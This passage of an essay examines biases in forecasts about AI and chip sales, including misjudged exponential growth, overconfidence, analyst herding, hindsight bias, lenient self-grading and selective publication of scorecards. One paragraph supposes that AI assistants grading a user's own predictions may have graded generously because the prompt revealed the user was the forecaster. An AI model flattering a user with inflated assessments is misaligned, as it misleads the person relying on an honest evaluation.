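The way growth is presented also affects how well people predict it. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* underestimated growth most on an ordinary scale and did better on a logarithmic one, where exponential growth is a straight line. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people judged falling series much better than rising ones. So it might be easier to forecast the falling cost of a calculation than the rising number of calculations a dollar buys.

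These corrections help people extend a growth rate they already know, but don't help when the rate changes. Ajeya Cotra had heard that AI revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year, and the median forecast in the 2025 AI survey assumed similar growth, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The forecasters seem to have understood exponential growth well enough, but didn't expect it to speed up. Anyone with a spreadsheet can avoid the mistake that psychologists measure, so that mistake probably explains more about casual forecasts than professional ones.

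### Early on some things and low on others

These two biases push predictions about a single growing quantity in opposite directions. Someone who underestimates how fast chip sales grow will predict that they reach $1 trillion later than they actually do, not earlier.

The same person can overlook an obstacle to a household robot and underestimate growth in a chatbot's revenue, because the two forecasts are about different things. A useful household robot needs solutions to several unsolved problems, and any one of them can delay it. Revenue from a chatbot that already works depends mainly on how many people pay for it and how much computing power is available.

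Several forecasters have guessed too high on some questions and too low on others. Cotra's forecasts were too high for most benchmarks and too low for revenue, which she calls the reverse of the conventional wisdom about forecasting errors. HunterJay expected too much progress in robots and too little in AI-generated video. According to the AI Futures Project, its staff did particularly well on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark where progress was faster than the median forecast. But Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

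None of these records separates the two biases, though the 2025 survey comes closest. It was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, and Epoch AI says that about half of it concerned benchmarks and half real-world effects. But respondents predicted what would be true at the end of 2025, not when something would happen, so the survey couldn't measure errors in dates directly.

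A better test would ask the same people to predict when a growing quantity will pass a threshold, how large it will be on a fixed date, and when their own and other people's projects will be finished. People who misjudge exponential growth should predict too late a date for the threshold and too small a quantity on the fixed date. People with the planning fallacy should predict completion dates that are too early for their own projects but not for other people's.

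### Too much certainty

An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, or ranges that are too narrow. The best-known evidence is in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covers about two decades of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. About 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

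Asking for a worst case doesn't necessarily remove overconfidence. Buehler and colleagues also asked the thesis students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Fewer than half finished by the date they gave, although nearly all would have if those dates had been true worst cases.

A forecaster with a long record can correct for overconfidence. If events they rated at 90% have happened only 75% of the time, they should say 75% the next time they feel 90% sure. The same correction can be wrong for a crowd, because the median forecast can be too cautious when each member knows something different. That may be why moving Metaculus' forecasts closer to 0% or 100% improved accuracy on yes/no questions about AI.

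### What a forecaster gains or loses

A financial analyst who makes an unusual forecast and is wrong may lose their job. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to be dismissed for forecasts far from the consensus, after accounting for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus.

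However, analysts as a group may exaggerate their differences from the consensus. If they herded, each would publish a figure between their own estimate and the consensus, so results would tend to be higher than forecasts above the consensus and lower than forecasts below it. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who Herds?*, found the opposite pattern in earnings forecasts. Inexperienced analysts could still be less bold than experienced ones, even if analysts overall exaggerate their differences.

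Forecasts of chip-sales growth in 2025 ranged from 6% to 15%, with a consensus of about 11%, but sales grew 25.6%. Herding would pull the low forecasts up towards the consensus and tend to make them too high, but even the lowest was far too low. Most of the error must therefore have come from the forecasters' own beliefs rather than from copying each other. The narrow range could still be partly due to herding, or the forecasters could all have had the same data.

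Employers can also reward optimism. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job, after accounting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had helped to sell. In 2002, for example, New York's attorney general released emails in which internet analysts at Merrill Lynch privately disparaged shares that the firm was publicly recommending.

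Forecasters whose clients use predictions of total chip sales for budgeting don't have the same reason to be optimistic, and in recent years most of those predictions have been too low.

AI executives have a reason to promise early dates, because an ambitious forecast may attract investors and customers. Buehler and colleagues note that people who propose large construction projects may likewise deliberately underestimate the time and cost to win approval. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. His company sells models that write code, so the forecast also advertised its product. Taylor judged the forecast false "in the relevant sense", because she doesn't consider the number of lines of code a useful measure.

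An executive's statement alone doesn't show whether the executive was overoptimistic or trying to sell a product. A reminder of past delays may correct overoptimism but won't remove a reason to exaggerate. Readers can correct for either by checking how late the executive's earlier forecasts came true.

### Remembering a better forecast

Once people know what happened, they tend to think they expected it. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested this hindsight bias using President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow. Students in Israel gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to several months later, after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people took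 part.

About three-quarters of participants generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. The effect was weaker for events participants believed had not happened. Only 57% remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

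The change could be large. The line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers implies that someone who had given 20% to an event that later happened would remember giving about 61%. Their Brier score for that event would improve from 0.64 to 0.15 (lower is better). The line is probably least reliable for low probabilities, because unlikely events seldom happened.

A dated record of the probability prevents this mistake, but hindsight can still influence how difficult a grader thinks a prediction was or how they interpret vague wording. Asking people to ignore the outcome isn't enough. In an earlier experiment that Fischhoff and Beyth describe, people who tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome still gave answers closer to those of people who knew it than to those of people who didn't.

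Fischhoff (1975) argues that people aren't aware of their hindsight bias and that it can seriously limit what they learn from the past. The Center for the Study of Intelligence adds that intelligence analysts rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow. Someone who writes about AI and reviews a list of past predictions from memory may likewise see little reason to change how they forecast. If nobody rated the predictions for difficulty in advance, someone who hasn't followed the field could help by rating them before looking up any outcomes.

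### Excusing a miss

People also explain their own failures more generously than other people's. Buehler and colleagues asked students about times when they, or someone they knew, had finished an assignment later than expected. The students rated the causes of their own delays as more temporary than the causes of other people's, with averages of 4.7 and 3.8 on a seven-point scale, and as more specific to that one occasion.

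People who grade their own forecasts can use the same reasoning to turn a miss into a partial hit. If a model came out late because of a temporary chip shortage, the forecast can seem basically right to the person who made it. An outside grader is less likely to accept that excuse. The experiment studied explanations and didn't measure scores, so it doesn't show how many points self-graders gain.

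Letter grades make leniency easier because graders don't have to decide whether the prediction came true. In a scorecard published by SiliconANGLE (2025), forecasters gave themselves a C+ for predicting that AI inference at the edge, meaning outside central data centres, would bring in real revenue, and called the grade "probably generous".

Using AI assistants to grade predictions only partly solves the problem of bias. Taylor-Watt asked three assistants to grade "the AI predictions I made" but didn't say what would earn a high or low mark. His wording also revealed that he was the forecaster, which may have led them to grade more generously. A safer prompt would hide the forecaster's identity and include rules for partial credit.

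Misses can also drop out of a review or change meaning. HunterJay's second review omitted one of his claims, and the wording of a State of AI Report forecast about chip companies became broader. Both changes may have been accidental, but even small changes can affect the hit rate of a short list. With five hits out of ten, dropping one miss raises the hit rate from 50% to 56%, and also giving half credit for another raises it to 61%. Readers can detect a dropped prediction by comparing the number of verdicts with the number of original predictions.

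That check doesn't help with an openly selective review. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* covers only "some of" the research firm's hits and misses. Readers may learn from these examples but can't calculate a hit rate from them.

### Which records people see

The State of AI Report team says that most year-ahead commentary about AI is never checked. If those who do check are mainly forecasters who did well, published scorecards will make forecasters as a group look more skilful than they are.

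Suppose 100 writers each make ten predictions with a 50% chance of coming true, and only those with at least seven hits publish their results. On average, about 17 will publish, with a hit rate of about 74%, even though none of the writers has any skill. Writers can avoid this bias by promising to publish the results when they publish their predictions. Readers also need to know which writers made that promise and didn't keep it.

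Attention to bold forecasts has the opposite effect. People share a prediction that AI will replace half of all office workers within months more readily than a prediction that it won't. For this reason, Taylor's collection probably contains too many early dates. Tetlock also found that experts the media often consulted were more overconfident than less prominent ones. Someone who judges all forecasters by the predictions they happen to see will therefore probably underrate them.

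Easy predictions can raise a writer's hit rate again, as the near-certain ones on HunterJay's list did. Because some of these effects raise hit rates and others lower them, subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a hit rate for bias. A collector can reduce these biases by choosing the forecasters and dates before looking at any predictions, then grading every prediction those people made.

### Bias or shared bad luck

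TechSoda argues that the chip industry's forecasting errors in late 2025 were a systematic bias, not random noise, because they were all in the same direction. But the outcomes were correlated, so one unexpected jump in memory demand could make most of the forecasts too low even if every forecast was unbiased.

Forecasts of total chip sales were mostly too low in all four years from 2023 to 2026, counting the latest estimate for 2026. Even if the years were independent and errors were equally likely in either direction, all four would point the same way one time in eight. The last three years belong to the same AI boom, so the evidence of a consistent bias is weaker still. TechSoda says that for three or four decades the classic mistake in the memory market was to be too optimistic at the peak. Together, these errors fit a tendency to miss booms and turning points better than a permanent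 tendency to guess low.

A large miss can come from bad luck or overconfidence. A forecaster who thought chip sales had a 5% chance of doubling in 2026 could fairly call a doubling bad luck, but one who had never considered the possibility was overconfident. A point forecast such as 26% growth doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought a doubling was.
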